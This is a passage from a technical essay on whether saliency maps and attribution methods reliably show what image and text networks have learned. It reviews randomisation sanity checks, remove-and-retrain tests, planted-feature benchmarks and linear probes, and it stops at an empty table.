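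The first was to include black pixels. Nearly 80 per cent of a typical MNIST image is black, and with a black baseline those pixels get zero attribution from any network. These shared zeros alone produce a high rank correlation. If a fraction z of the pixels is zero in both maps and the remaining values are positive and unrelated, the expected correlation is about

3z / (3z + (1 − z)²),

which is 0.86 for z = 0.5 and 0.98 for z = 0.8. When Sundararajan and Taly compared only the nonblack pixels of 50 digits, the correlation fell to about 0.4 as soon as they randomised the output layer. That is no better than chance here, because multiplying the same digit by two random vectors gives an average correlation of 0.424.

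The second choice was to take absolute values. When the signs were kept, the correlation over all pixels dropped to 0. Strokes that were entirely positive in the trained network's map broke into positive and negative pieces.

*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) supports this diagnosis. It computed integrated gradients and several related methods without the final multiplication by the input, and all the resulting maps changed when the weights were randomised. The persistent outline of the object therefore seems to come from the multiplication. In *Sanity Checks*, Adebayo and colleagues reported both signed and absolute correlations, and they agree that the input dominates the product, especially when most of the image is black. They still have a good practical point, because someone looking at an absolute-value map of a digit could easily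 mistake a random network's map for a trained one's.

Sundararajan and Taly also found that the sum of the integrated gradients over the image approached 0 as they randomised more layers. Their pictures do not show this drop because they scaled each one to its own minimum and maximum. The drop gives some support for linking small attributions to a lack of learning, but the random weights had a standard deviation of 0.01, so it may partly reflect small weights rather than missing features. The result also covers only one attribution method and one dataset.

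### The influence of the task

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that MNIST and ImageNet are poor tests because the object is nearly always the only thing of interest in the image. If a random network's map traces the digit and a trained network relies on the digit, the two maps can look alike even if the attribution rule works perfectly.

They therefore designed tasks in which part of the image is irrelevant. In one, they deleted the bottom half of some MNIST digits and trained a network to tell whole digits from halved ones. In another, they added a rectangle or an empty circle to some of the digits, then trained one network to identify the addition and another to identify the digit. In a third, they placed two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. A ResNet18 was about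 77 per cent accurate on the photographs.

On these tasks, both plain gradients and guided backpropagation produced different maps for trained and random networks. In the espresso example, the map of a random ResNet18 was bright on both photographs, although the network had learned nothing about baboons. The trained network's map was bright only on the espresso, because the network had learned that the baboon was irrelevant.

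This is the most direct evidence here about the likelihood ratio, although it consists of example images with no count of how often the pattern occurs. It supports reading a faint region as unused on this task rather than not yet learned.

The argument is weaker as a defence of guided backpropagation, because a rule that responds to the weights on specially designed tasks can still fail to do so on the ordinary task someone wants to explain. Yona and Greenfeld themselves conclude that a test both rules pass may be too weak to distinguish them.

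### Noise and surviving layers

Binder and colleagues accept that explanations should depend on the weights, but argue that how much an explanation changes when the weights are randomised is a bad measure of its quality.

One is that noise does very well on the test. SSIM multiplies a term for the average brightness of two patches by

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C),

where σ_AB is the covariance of the two patches, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. Two unrelated noise maps have a covariance near zero, so their similarity is near zero too, which counts as a perfect result. Adebayo and colleagues' own calibration agrees with this: on 50 ImageNet images, the average similarity between a gradient map and pure Gaussian noise was within 0.002 of zero on all four measures. Gradients in deep ReLU networks look much like noise, so they would score well whether or not their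 pattern meant anything.

The other reason is that randomising from the top leaves much of the network intact. If the lower layers do not respond to a pixel, the output cannot depend on it, whatever weights the upper layers have. Strong responses in the lower layers also tend to keep their influence. Suppose two equally large groups of neurons feed into one neuron through random weights, and every activation is 10 in one group and 1 in the other. When the strong group's total contribution is positive, the weak group's is larger only about 3 per cent of the time.

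Binder and colleagues kept the lower layers of a trained VGG-16, randomised everything from layer 12 upwards with five different seeds, and computed maps with layer-wise relevance propagation. A lake surface, grass and skin stayed dark in the maps with every seed. Such smooth areas would probably be dark with any upper layers, so their darkness is hardly evidence about what the upper layers have learned.

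Binder and colleagues found that guided backpropagation beat plain gradients, gradient × input and integrated gradients in an occlusion test on 1,000 ImageNet images, even though it fails the sanity checks. The test replaced the highest-ranked regions with blurred copies and measured how far the prediction fell. A map that merely outlines the object can do well in an occlusion test, so this disagreement does not show which test is right. They recommend using randomisation only as a yes-or-no test of whether the weights have any effect on a map.

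### The revised tests

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the test in two ways. One, Smooth MPRT (model parameter randomisation test), averages each map over 50 noisy copies of the image before comparing it. This strongly raised the similarity scores of gradient-based methods, so part of their earlier advantage had come from noise. The largest difference between methods narrowed only slightly, from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18.

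Efficient MPRT doesn't compare the two maps pixel by pixel. It sorts the attribution values of each map into bins, computes the entropy of the resulting histogram, and reports the relative increase after all the weights become random:

(entropy after − entropy before) / entropy before.

An increase from 2.0 to 2.5 gives a score of 0.25. The reasoning is that a random network's decisions contain less structure, so an explanation of them should be more disordered. By this measure, guided backpropagation ranked above plain gradients and SmoothGrad, the reverse of their order in *Sanity Checks*.

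The new ranking is not clearly better. A histogram does not record where the values are, so moving every bright pixel to the other side of the image would leave the entropy unchanged. A purely random attribution also did not always rank last. Hedström and colleagues scored the reliability of all three tests from 0 to 1, and the revised tests usually scored higher than the original, but often only slightly. Efficient MPRT scored 0.74 against the original's 0.60 with one set of methods on MNIST, but 0.630 against 0.637 with another set on ImageNet and VGG-16.

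All ten attribution methods changed somewhat when the weights were randomised, so all passed the yes-or-no test, but none changed as much as an ideal explanation would have. The histogram implicitly rescales the values, so this version also doesn't measure whether a random network's map is fainter.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Recent papers still disagree about how to measure the change in saliency maps when a network is randomised. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) fully randomised an image classifier and compared 28 maps per method before and after.

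| Method | Cosine similarity | Rank correlation | Overlap of the top 10% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Integrated gradients | 0.628 | 0.086 | 0.225 |
| Token Grad-CAM | 0.919 | 0.028 | 0.189 |
| RISE (a perturbation method) | 0.999 | −0.076 | 0.096 |

RISE's map hardly changed, as measured by cosine similarity, when the trained weights were removed. However, the new map was unrelated to the old one by rank correlation and by overlap, which would be about 0.10 for two unrelated rankings. The measures can disagree in this way when a map is smooth, because its pixels can change rank with only small changes in value. For example, the maps (10, 11, 12) and (12, 11, 10) have a cosine similarity of 0.99, although they rank the pixels in opposite orders.

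In *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), the measures disagreed the other way round. After the last three layers of a VGG16 were randomised, maps from a variant of relevance propagation had a rank correlation of about 1.00 and a HOG similarity of 0.99 with the originals, but an SSIM of only 0.45 to 0.56. Whether a method passes the randomisation test can therefore depend on the measure used.

*Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) compared a ResNet-50 trained from scratch with one pretrained on ImageNet. Randomising layers degraded the pretrained network's explanations more, which suggests that they depended more on learned weights. The plain gradient maps still looked noisy.

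*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) extends the argument to other methods. It is named after a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "active" regions because they had not corrected for the number of tests they ran. The paper repeats the exercise on 300 film reviews with BERT, a language model, given random weights. Some of the model's internal activations correlated with whether a review was positive, and a simple classifier trained on the activations predicted this better than chance. Correcting for multiple tests would probably remove the correlations. The harder cases, according to the paper, are effects that are large compared with chance but not compared with a randomised network. It therefore proposes testing every finding against networks of the same architecture with random weights.

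### What a matched control needs

A fair test of whether a region of the map is faint because the network did not learn it changes only the training. The control should have the same architecture as the trained network and be initialised as in that network's own training recipe, not with weights of an arbitrary standard deviation of 0.01. Both networks should get the same images in the same units, and both maps should use the same logit difference, attribution rule and colour scale.

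A comparison needs several random networks, because the map from any one of them may be unusual. *Beyond Prediction Accuracy* (2026), which compares image networks with recordings of brain activity, used four random seeds for each architecture. Its results differed less between seeds than between random and pretrained networks, but they varied more between seeds for ResNet and VGG than for a vision transformer. Saliency maps of single images could well vary more than these results did.

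The following invented figures show why raw magnitudes are needed. They give the average gradient magnitude on two parts of a handwritten 4.

| | Cross-bar | Stem |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 19 untrained networks, lowest to highest | 0.03–0.07 | 0.03–0.07 |
| Trained network A | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Trained network B | 0.001 | 0.05 |

When each trained network's map is scaled to its own maximum, the cross-bar looks nearly black. Without that scaling, network A's bar is as bright as before training and only the stem has changed, as one would expect if training had taught the network nothing about the bar. Network B's bar is fainter than in all 19 untrained networks, which would have a 1 in 20 chance of happening if B were just another untrained network. Training probably flattened the output there. The network may have learned to ignore the bar, or learned it so well that its response is saturated.

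Weight decay could also have shrunk the gradient in B, even if the network learned nothing about the bar. A comparison with untrained networks cannot rule this out, because they have had no weight decay. A second control is needed, which is a network trained in the same way on a task where the bar is irrelevant, like Yona and Greenfeld's made-up tasks. Shuffled labels are less suitable, because a network that memorises individual digits may well use the bar to tell them apart.

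## Tests on networks and data whose relevant features are known

Control networks help estimate how often a map is faint when a network has not learned a feature. The likelihood ratio also depends on how often the map is faint when the network has learned it. To estimate this, researchers choose the data, the labels or even the weights so that a network is certain to use the feature. A feature deliberately introduced in this way is called a planted feature.

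A saliency map of such a network can contain false negatives, which are dark areas on features the network uses, and false positives, which are bright areas on features it does not use. False negatives directly undermine conclusions drawn from a faint map. False positives matter less, although they can dim the rest of a map that is scaled to its own maximum.

### A good predictor with zero weight

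Suppose a linear model has to recover a signal s from two inputs. The input x₁ is the signal itself, and x₂ is the signal plus independent noise n. The model's output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, so its error is

w₁s + w₂(s + n) − s = (w₁ + w₂ − 1)s + w₂n.

This is zero for every s and n only if w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0. The best possible model therefore has a zero gradient with respect to x₂, although x₂ can be an excellent predictor. For example, if the signal has a variance of 1 and the noise a variance of 0.25, x₂ has a correlation of 0.89 with the signal but gets no weight because x₁ is a better predictor.

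A gradient map can understate an informative input even when the better input is noisy too. With noise variances of 0.1 for x₁ and 1 for x₂, the least-squares weights are 0.83 and 0.08. On the map, x₂ would be a tenth as bright as x₁, although x₂ has a correlation of 0.71 with the signal.

An input's gradient can be split among exact copies of that input, as happens when a digit is enlarged by copying its pixels. If 100 inputs all equal s and the target is also s, a linear model gives the right answer with any weights that add up to 1, and a weak penalty on squared weights leads to a weight of 0.01 on each input.

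### A useless predictor with full weight

Now let x₁ = s + d and x₂ = d, where d is a disturbance unrelated to the signal. For example, x₁ could be the brightness of a mole in a photograph and x₂ the brightness of the skin beside it, which varies only with the lighting. The error is

(w₁ − 1)s + (w₁ + w₂)d,

so the best weights are (1, −1). The gradient is as large at x₂ as at x₁, although x₂ on its own says nothing about the signal. Statisticians call such an input a suppressor variable, because the model uses it to cancel a disturbance elsewhere. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) uses this example to show what goes wrong when people read weights as importance.

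Haufe and colleagues discussed the problem in 2014 for linear models of brain recordings. The activation pattern is an alternative to the weights that describes how strongly the signal appears in each input. When a model recovers the signal exactly, the pattern is the covariance of each input with the output, divided by the variance of the output.

| Inputs | Weights | Activation pattern | Does changing x₂ alone change the output? |
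| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| x₁ = s, x₂ = s + n | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | no |
| x₁ = s + d, x₂ = d | (1, −1) | (1, 0) | yes |

The weights correctly describe how the model uses x₂ in both rows, and the activation pattern correctly describes what x₂ reveals about the signal, but neither can replace the other. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) points out that in a linear model, gradient-based scores and layer-wise relevance propagation reduce to the weights, so they also highlight suppressors.

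Several benchmarks use artificial data whose relevant features are known. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) covers the linear case, and *XAI-TRIS* (2023) extends the tests to non-linear image tasks. *EXACT* (2024), a platform for such tests, includes images with a T shape near the top left corner for one class and an L shape near the bottom right for the other. Each shape consists of four 8 × 8-pixel blocks on a noisy background.

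Smoothing the noise turns background pixels into suppressors. Suppose the noise at a pixel just outside the T has the same variance as the noise at a pixel inside it, and the two have a correlation of 0.8. The best linear model then gives the outside pixel −0.8 times the inside pixel's weight, to subtract their shared noise. In all these benchmarks, popular attribution methods assigned importance to suppressors.

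Whether that is a mistake depends on what "important" means. *Scrutinizing XAI* defines an important feature as one that is statistically dependent on the target, so any brightness on a suppressor counts as a false positive. But the model does use the suppressor. With s = 0.3 and d = 0.5, the output is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, and setting x₂ to zero raises it to 0.8. The same definition would make the zero weight on the noisy copy of the signal a false negative, although the model ignores that input.

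The statistical definition suits a researcher who wants to find where a disease shows up in a scan. The weights correctly show what the network uses in both models. The noisy copy still matters for interpreting faint maps because it shows that successful training can produce a zero on a predictive feature.

### Remove and retrain

Nobody can work out by hand which features a deep photograph classifier relies on, so Hooker and colleagues proposed an indirect test called remove-and-retrain, or ROAR. It ranks the pixels of every image by attribution, blanks out the highest-ranked ones in both the training and the test images, and trains a new network on what remains. If the ranking was good, the new network should do badly. Retraining is necessary because the old network was not trained on images with blanked-out pixels and might fail for that reason alone. In these tests, several methods, including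 plain gradients, did no better than a random ranking.

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, adapted the test to compare bright pixels with dim ones. Their measure, DiffROAR, uses two new networks. One sees only the k per cent of pixels with the largest gradients in each image, and the other sees only the k per cent with the smallest:

DiffROAR(k) = accuracy from the top k% − accuracy from the bottom k%.

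If the network trained on the bright pixels reaches 60 per cent accuracy and the one trained on the dim pixels reaches 70 per cent, DiffROAR is −10 points, which means the dim pixels predicted the class better. A random ranking gives a DiffROAR of zero on average.

Shah and colleagues applied this to gradients of the predicted class's logit and averaged over five runs. ImageNet-10 is a set of 80,000 ImageNet photographs grouped into ten broad classes. The last three rows give results for additional convolutional architectures, scored at k = 20 per cent.

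| Data or network | DiffROAR after ordinary training | DiffROAR after adversarial training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| House numbers, fully connected network | positive for every k below 100% | higher, by roughly 10 to 30 points at k = 10% |
| Fashion-MNIST, fully connected network | near zero for most k | positive for every k below 100% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet50 | negative for k below about 40% | positive |
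| ImageNet-10, ResNet18 | negative for k below about 40% | positive |
| DenseNet121 | about −5 points | about 15 points |
| InceptionV3 | about 2 points | about 15 points |
| VGG11 | about 1 point | about 15 points |

For ordinary ResNets, then, a new network learned more about the class from the pixels that were darkest in a gradient map than from the brightest ones. This is close to the opposite of what someone reading the map would assume. The result held when Shah and colleagues differentiated the loss instead of the logit, filled the blanks with noise instead of zeros, and changed the learning rate and other retraining settings.

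The adversarially trained networks did much better, and training against stronger attacks widened the gap. Such networks tend to have smaller gradients, so the smaller gradients were more informative here.

DiffROAR measures what a new network can learn from the pixels, which may differ from what the original network used. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that the test assumes both networks learn the same features. This assumption can fail, as it does for the linear model with a noisy copy. If we remove x₁ and retrain, the new model switches to x₂ and does nearly as well, so x₁ looks unimportant even though the original model used only x₁. When every input carries the same information, all rankings of the inputs score equally well.

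The mask can also affect the result. The pattern of kept pixels depends on the original network's prediction and may itself reveal the class. If the bright pixels cluster in one place while the dim ones are scattered, the dim ones may preserve a sparse but recognisable version of the whole picture. These problems make it hard to tell how much of a −5 is due to the gradient.

### Digits and null blocks

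Shah and colleagues made a dataset, BlockMNIST, in which they knew where the class information was. Each image consists of two 28 × 28 blocks, stacked in random order. The signal block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class. The null block contains a square with lines through it, which is the same for both classes.

Ordinary and adversarially trained networks all reached 99.99 per cent accuracy. Since only the digit differs between the classes, the networks must have used it. Setting the whole null block to zero changed almost none of their predictions.

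The gradient maps of an ordinary fully connected network and ResNet18 were nevertheless bright on both blocks, while those of the adversarially trained networks were bright only on the digit. The same happened with other pairs of digits and with all ten digits as classes.

Shah and colleagues suspected that the gradient was highlighting places where a digit could have been. They call this feature leakage, because one image's map shows where informative features are in other images. They tested this with a version of the dataset in which the digit is always on top. The ordinary networks' maps then became dark on the null block, as expected if leakage was the cause. These networks' accuracy fell to about 55 per cent when the digit was at the bottom, so they had also learned its position.

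Changing the attribution method did not help much. Integrated gradients, SmoothGrad, guided backpropagation, layer-wise relevance propagation and occlusion (covering one patch at a time) all highlighted the null block for the ordinary networks. In some images, layer-wise relevance propagation highlighted only the null block.

Leakage is a false positive if the map is supposed to show what the network relied on in this image. The map may still show sensitivity correctly, because adding digit-shaped ink to the null block could well change the score. Shah and colleagues accept that this looks natural in hindsight, but worry that people will take the square itself to be relevant.

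The digit was bright too, so the experiment doesn't show that ordinary gradients miss it. The experiment also doesn't establish which strokes should be bright. A network can tell a 0 from a 1 by the middle of the digit alone, so a dark outer stroke would not necessarily be an error.

Shah and colleagues also checked whether the poor maps were left over from the random starting weights. On four image datasets, gradients after training were at least ten times larger than before training and uncorrelated with their earlier values. This somewhat supports reading a uniformly faint map as a sign of little training, provided the network was trained in the ordinary way and the maps being compared use the same raw scale. It does not help interpret a map that is faint in only one place.

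### The theorem on feature leakage

Shah and colleagues prove that leakage occurs in a simplified setting. In its simplest version, each example has ten inputs. One of the first five, chosen at random, equals the label (+1 or −1), and the other nine are zero. The last five inputs are therefore never informative.

An obvious solution is to add up the first five:

S = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅.

If x₃ = 1 and the other four of the first five inputs are 0, the score is 1 and the answer is right. But the gradient is (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) whichever of the five holds the signal, so the saliency map highlights all five inputs, including the four that contributed nothing to the score.

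The theorem says that a much more flexible network can end up in the same place. In the general version, each input is a block of d̃ numbers, and there are d blocks. One of the first d/2 blocks contains the label times a fixed pattern, and all blocks contain noise of size up to η. The result rests on these assumptions:

- The network has one hidden layer of ReLU neurons and is infinitely wide.
- Training uses gradient descent on the logistic loss and converges. An earlier result by Chizat and Bach then implies that it reaches a max-margin classifier, one that makes the smallest margin on any example as large as possible.
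- The noise is small, with η < 1/(10d).

Under these assumptions, there is a max-margin classifier whose loss gradient has the same nonzero size on each of the first d/2 blocks and is zero on the others, for every example. The theorem does not guarantee that training will find this classifier rather than another with an equal margin. In practice, though, real networks behaved as predicted. With 10,000 hidden neurons and ten inputs, ordinary training led to 100 per cent accuracy and roughly equal gradients on all five informative inputs.

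Here a zero gradient is quite good evidence that an input is uninformative, since all the zeros are on inputs that carry no information in any image. The gradient does not show which informative input was active.

Adversarial training produced the opposite pattern. The map was bright only on the input that held the signal. Shah and colleagues conjecture that a network trained this way approaches, up to a constant factor,

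S = Σ [ReLU(3xᵢ − 1) − ReLU(−3xᵢ − 1)], summed over the first five inputs.

The thresholds protect the network from attack. Suppose x₃ = 1 and an attacker lowers every input by 0.35. The plain sum drops from 1 to −0.75, which gives the wrong class. In the thresholded network, x₃ = 0.65 contributes 0.95 and each of the other four inputs contributes −0.05, so the score is 0.75 and the class is still correct.

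The gradient for the original input is 3 at x₃ and 0 at the other four inputs, because their neurons are below threshold. Yet the network has learned all five inputs, and raising x₁ from 0 to 1 would add 2 to the score. The cleaner map is therefore the one with zeros on learned features. Those zeros correctly show that the features are absent from this image, but they don't show that the network never learned x₁.

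### Does the network use what the experimenter planted?

In any test with planted features, the network may solve the task in a way the designers did not intend. For example, in *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network on two images, one per class. One image had a rectangle in the centre and a smaller one at the top left edge, and the other had a circle in the centre and another at the lower right edge. The network classified both images correctly. Its accuracy stayed at 100 per cent when they showed it only the edge objects, but fell to 50 per cent, the same as guessing, when they showed it only the central objects.

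The experimenters had planted two features, but the network had not learned the one formed by the central objects. A benchmark that treated those objects as relevant would count a dark centre in the map as a false negative, even though the map would be right. In a case like this, it is correct to infer from a faint map that the network has not learned the feature.

The objection affects one of the best-known tests of whether maps reveal spurious features, which are features that correlate with the label in the training data but have no real connection to it. Adebayo and colleagues (2020) trained networks to tell dogs from birds in images where the background always matched the class, and assumed that a correct map would highlight only the background. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, trained a network on the same dataset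 and found that it was accurate with the background alone, with the animal alone and with both. So a map that highlighted the animal or left the background dim wasn't necessarily wrong.

Several designs test or ensure which features the network uses. In BlockMNIST, only one block of each image is informative, and researchers check that blanking the other makes no difference. Taimeskhanov and colleagues cut the connections from part of the image, which guarantees that the network cannot use that part, but this test can reveal only false positives. Other designs measure the network's reliance on the relevant feature, force the network to use it, or set the weights by hand.

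### Measuring reliance with pasted objects

Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, pasted objects such as dogs and backpacks into photographs of scenes such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. They used ten kinds of object and ten kinds of scene in every combination, 100,000 images in all. They trained one ResNet50 to classify the object and another to classify the scene. They then removed one part of the images to test what each network's predictions depended on.

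| Images | Object network | Scene network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Object and scene | 91.1% | 94.0% |
| Object only, on grey | 93.1% | 9.8% |
| Scene only | 9.7% | 95.5% |

Guessing among ten classes gives 10 per cent accuracy. The same dog is therefore essential to one network and useless to the other, which is the contrast needed to calculate a likelihood ratio.

Yang and Kim designed their scores to detect false positives. They note that a method returning zero everywhere would look perfect if the only test were for low attributions on unimportant objects. They therefore also measured contrast, which is the object's average attribution in the object network minus its average attribution in the scene network. Grad-CAM had the largest contrast of the pixel-based methods. Plain gradients had low contrast, so the object was not much brighter in the saliency maps for the network that had to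 use it to classify images.

This is fairly direct evidence that the brightness of a gradient map is a poor guide to what a network has learned, but the contrast, meaning the difference between the two networks' averages, partly reflects scale. Yang and Kim scaled each map to between 0 and 1 before averaging. Suppose a sparse gradient map averages 0.06 on objects in the network for which they matter and 0.03 in the other, while a smooth Grad-CAM map averages 0.6 and 0.3. Both methods give maps that are twice as bright in the first network, but the contrast is 0.03 for the gradient map and 0.3 for Grad-CAM.

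In a further series of ten networks, all trained to name scenes, reliance on dogs varied more gradually. In the first network's training data, every bamboo forest contained a dog and no other scene did. For later networks, dogs appeared in more and more kinds of scene, until they were in all ten kinds and no longer helped to identify the scene.

| Scene types with a dog | 1 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 10 |
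| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy on bamboo forests with the dog | 97% | 96% | 96% | 95% | 92% | 95% |
| Accuracy without the dog | 78% | 81% | 78% | 81% | 93% | 93% |

The networks stopped relying on the dog once it appeared in about six kinds of scene. Grad-CAM's attribution to the dog closely tracked this change, while plain gradients, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients changed far less. But even the first network was 78 per cent accurate without the dog, so it could classify most images from the bamboo, and a modest attribution to the dog would be reasonable.

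Plain gradients did better on the false-positive scores. In the scene network, a pasted object should get less attribution than the scenery it covers, and this held more often for plain gradients and Grad-CAM than for the other methods. These two methods were also least affected by a dog-like patch that Yang and Kim optimised to leave the logits almost unchanged. For most other methods, adding the patch greatly increased the attribution where it was placed in over 80 per cent of images. Some of that attribution may be justified, however, because a patch can have effects on the output that cancel out.

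Different methods do best on different scores. The contrast score is the most useful for a reader worried about faint maps, because a method can avoid false positives by making its whole map faint.

### Forcing a network to use the feature

Zhou and colleagues change the labels so that the original content of the images no longer predicts them. They keep each label with probability r and flip it otherwise. With r = 0.5, the new labels are random, and no classifier can expect more than 50 per cent accuracy from the original images. They then alter the images according to the new labels, for instance by adding a watermark to every positive one. Any network with accuracy clearly above 50 per cent must be using the alteration.

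Researchers trained 100 ResNet-34 networks from scratch on pairs of similar bird species, each with one of five alterations: a watermark, blurring, pixel noise, or a change of brightness or hue. Seventy per cent of the networks were more than 95 per cent accurate. The chance of reaching that accuracy on 200 test images by guessing is practically zero.

For each map, they computed the share of the total absolute attribution that fell inside the altered region:

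Attr% = Σ |sᵢ| inside the region / Σ |sᵢ| over the whole image.

The share of saliency that falls inside the altered region should be close to 100 per cent. If different alterations mark different classes, the region has to include every place where an alteration could appear, because a missing watermark is also evidence of the class. For a map of random values, the share would be the fraction of the image that the region covers.

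None of the five methods tested (plain gradients, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP) was consistently close to 100 per cent. SHAP did best, averaging 69 per cent for regions covering 40 per cent of the image. The methods generally detected the presence of a watermark better than its absence, even though both determined the network's answer.

Zhou and colleagues also followed the share during training. As accuracy on the altered images rises, the network must be relying more on the alteration, so the share should rise too. It rose most consistently for SHAP with watermarks, but the trend was weak or noisy for the other combinations, so the map often hardly reflected the change in the network. This is the closest any result here comes to testing premises 3 and 4, because it compares the same network before and after it has learned a feature.

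However, a low share does not distinguish between the two kinds of error, because either a dark altered region or brightness in the rest of the image can produce it. Raw gradient magnitudes in the region, before and after learning, would show more directly whether the region is faint. The test also doesn't establish which part of a watermark the network uses, so one dark letter does not count as an error.

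They also let the original content regain some of its value by raising r. Suppose r = 0.8 and the network is perfect. The original features alone then allow at most 80 per cent accuracy, the alteration alone allows 100 per cent, and neither allows 50 per cent. Shapley values average each group's added accuracy over both orders of adding them:

- alteration: ½ · [(1 − 0.5) + (1 − 0.8)] = 0.35
- original content: ½ · [(0.8 − 0.5) + (1 − 1)] = 0.15

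The alteration's share is then 0.35/0.5, or 70 per cent. In general, the share should be at least 1.5 − r. Plain gradients met this minimum for watermarks, but only on images that had one. They did not meet it for the other kinds of alteration.

An experiment on text gave a particularly clear false negative, although it tested attention weights and not gradients. Zhou and colleagues randomly labelled beer reviews as positive or negative, then changed every article to "the" in the positive reviews and to "a" in the negative ones. The network was over 97 per cent accurate, so it must have used the articles. Yet the articles received 8.6 per cent of the attention, only slightly more than their 7.9 per cent share of the words.

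### Setting the weights by hand

The relevant features are known with most certainty when a network's weights are written by hand instead of trained. Zhang and colleagues did this for a convolutional network that finds the most common colour in an image. The network detects each colour, counts its pixels and uses the counts as logits, so every coloured pixel matters equally.

The detector builds on a small circuit that recognises one whole number. To check whether x is greater than i, it computes

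I₍>i₎(x) = ReLU(ReLU(x − i) − ReLU(x − i − 1)),

which is 0 for whole numbers up to i and 1 above that. To recognise 5, it subtracts the result for "greater than 5" from the result for "greater than 4" and applies another ReLU. Inputs of 4, 5 and 6 give 0, 1 and 0. A pixel has the right colour if its red, green and blue values all match.

Zhang and colleagues did not test plain gradients, and this circuit would be poorly suited to such a test. Between whole numbers, the output rises linearly from 0 at 4 to 1 at 5, then falls linearly to 0 at 6. The slope is 1 to the left of 5 and −1 to the right, so the derivative at 5 does not exist. Software that sets the slope of a ReLU at zero to 0 would return a derivative of 1 there, while a symmetric finite difference would give 0. A designed network's relevant features are known with certainty, but its output may respond to small input changes very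 differently from a trained network's.

Saliency maps can be scored separately for false positives and false negatives, using precision and recall. Precision is the share of absolute attribution that falls on relevant pixels, so low precision means many false positives. Recall is the average attribution on the relevant pixels after scaling the map to a maximum of 1, so low recall means false negatives.

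Integrated gradients had much better precision when the baseline was the true background colour, a dark grey of (20, 20, 20), than when it was black. The two colours look almost the same to a person. Grad-CAM had high recall, but enlarging its coarse map reduced its precision. DeepSHAP, a variant of DeepLIFT, found the relevant pixels but often gave them the wrong sign.

Because recall depends on the map's maximum, a single very large attribution can lower it sharply. If four relevant pixels have attributions of 1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 and all other attributions are zero, precision is 1 but recall is 0.325.

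Zhang and colleagues also used the designed network to check tests that blank out or restore pixels in order of attribution. They gave the network extra channels that respond unpredictably to unfamiliar colours, as a trained network might. They then ranked the attribution methods by these tests and by agreement with the known answer, and computed the correlation between the rankings.

| Test | With unpredictable responses | Without |
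| --- | --- | --- |
| Restoring pixels (insertion) | 0.02 | 0.42 |
| Removing pixels (deletion) | 0.47 | 0.61 |
| Removing random sets of pixels (Sensitivity-N) | 0.65 | 0.81 |

The ranking includes only eight methods, so these correlations are rough. Still, the correlation of 0.02 suggests that an insertion test can be nearly useless when the blanked images are unlike any of the network's training images.

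### Trying out the map on a known case

People may not notice spurious features even when they have a saliency map. Shah and colleagues cite a study by Adebayo and colleagues in which participants failed to identify defective models from attributions and mostly relied on the models' predictions instead.

Zhou and colleagues recommend that, before analysing the real network, developers train networks that are guaranteed to use a known feature and check that the planned method highlights it. When a map is faint, the same procedure can quantify the evidence. For the cross-bar of a 4, for example, one could give digits random labels, add a bar of the same size and brightness to the positive ones, and train 20 networks. Another 20 would be trained on digits with the bar added at random, independently of the label.

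The figures in this example are invented. If the bar is faint, by a threshold fixed in advance, in the maps of 15 of the 20 networks that had no reason to learn it and 6 of the 20 that had to use it, the likelihood ratio is 0.75/0.30 = 2.5. If other evidence had made it 5 per cent likely that the real network had not learned the bar, a faint bar in its map would raise this to about 12 per cent. Even a measured ratio would apply only roughly to the real network, because a planted bar is an easier feature than the one in real handwriting.

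## Testing directly whether a feature was learned

Testing the real network directly is often easier than calibrating a saliency map on planted features, which requires training dozens of extra networks and still gives only a rough answer about the real one. A probe tests whether the network encodes a feature, changes to realistic inputs test whether it uses the feature, and small numerical steps test whether its output is locally sensitive to the feature.

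### Linear probes

A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict some property from a network's internal activations while the network's own weights stay fixed. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, used the simplest kind. If h is the list of activations at one layer, the probe computes

softmax(Wh + b),

and training adjusts only W and b. To test for the cross-bar of a 4, one could erase the bar from half of the images, collect the activations for all of them, fit a probe to predict which images have a bar, and measure its accuracy on new images. In the toy digit network, a probe for slant would be perfect, although the score ignores the slant.

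A probe measures how easily a linear classifier can extract a property from a layer, not how much information the layer contains. When Alain and Bengio fitted probes for the ImageNet classes to a trained ResNet-50, the error fell from 99 per cent at the pixels to 31 per cent at the last block, even though no layer can hold more information about an image than the pixels do.

A probe can also reach high accuracy on layers that have learned nothing. On MNIST, a probe had an error rate of 8 per cent on the raw pixels and only 2 per cent on the random features of an untrained convolutional network. An accuracy of 98 per cent is therefore evidence of learning only if the same probe is less accurate on an untrained network, matched in the same way as for saliency maps.

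### Control tasks

The probe itself may also have learned the task. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) tested for this with probes that predict parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, a language model. They gave every word a random tag, so that "dog" might count as a preposition wherever it occurred. A probe can predict these tags only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on real tags minus its accuracy on random ones.

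| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
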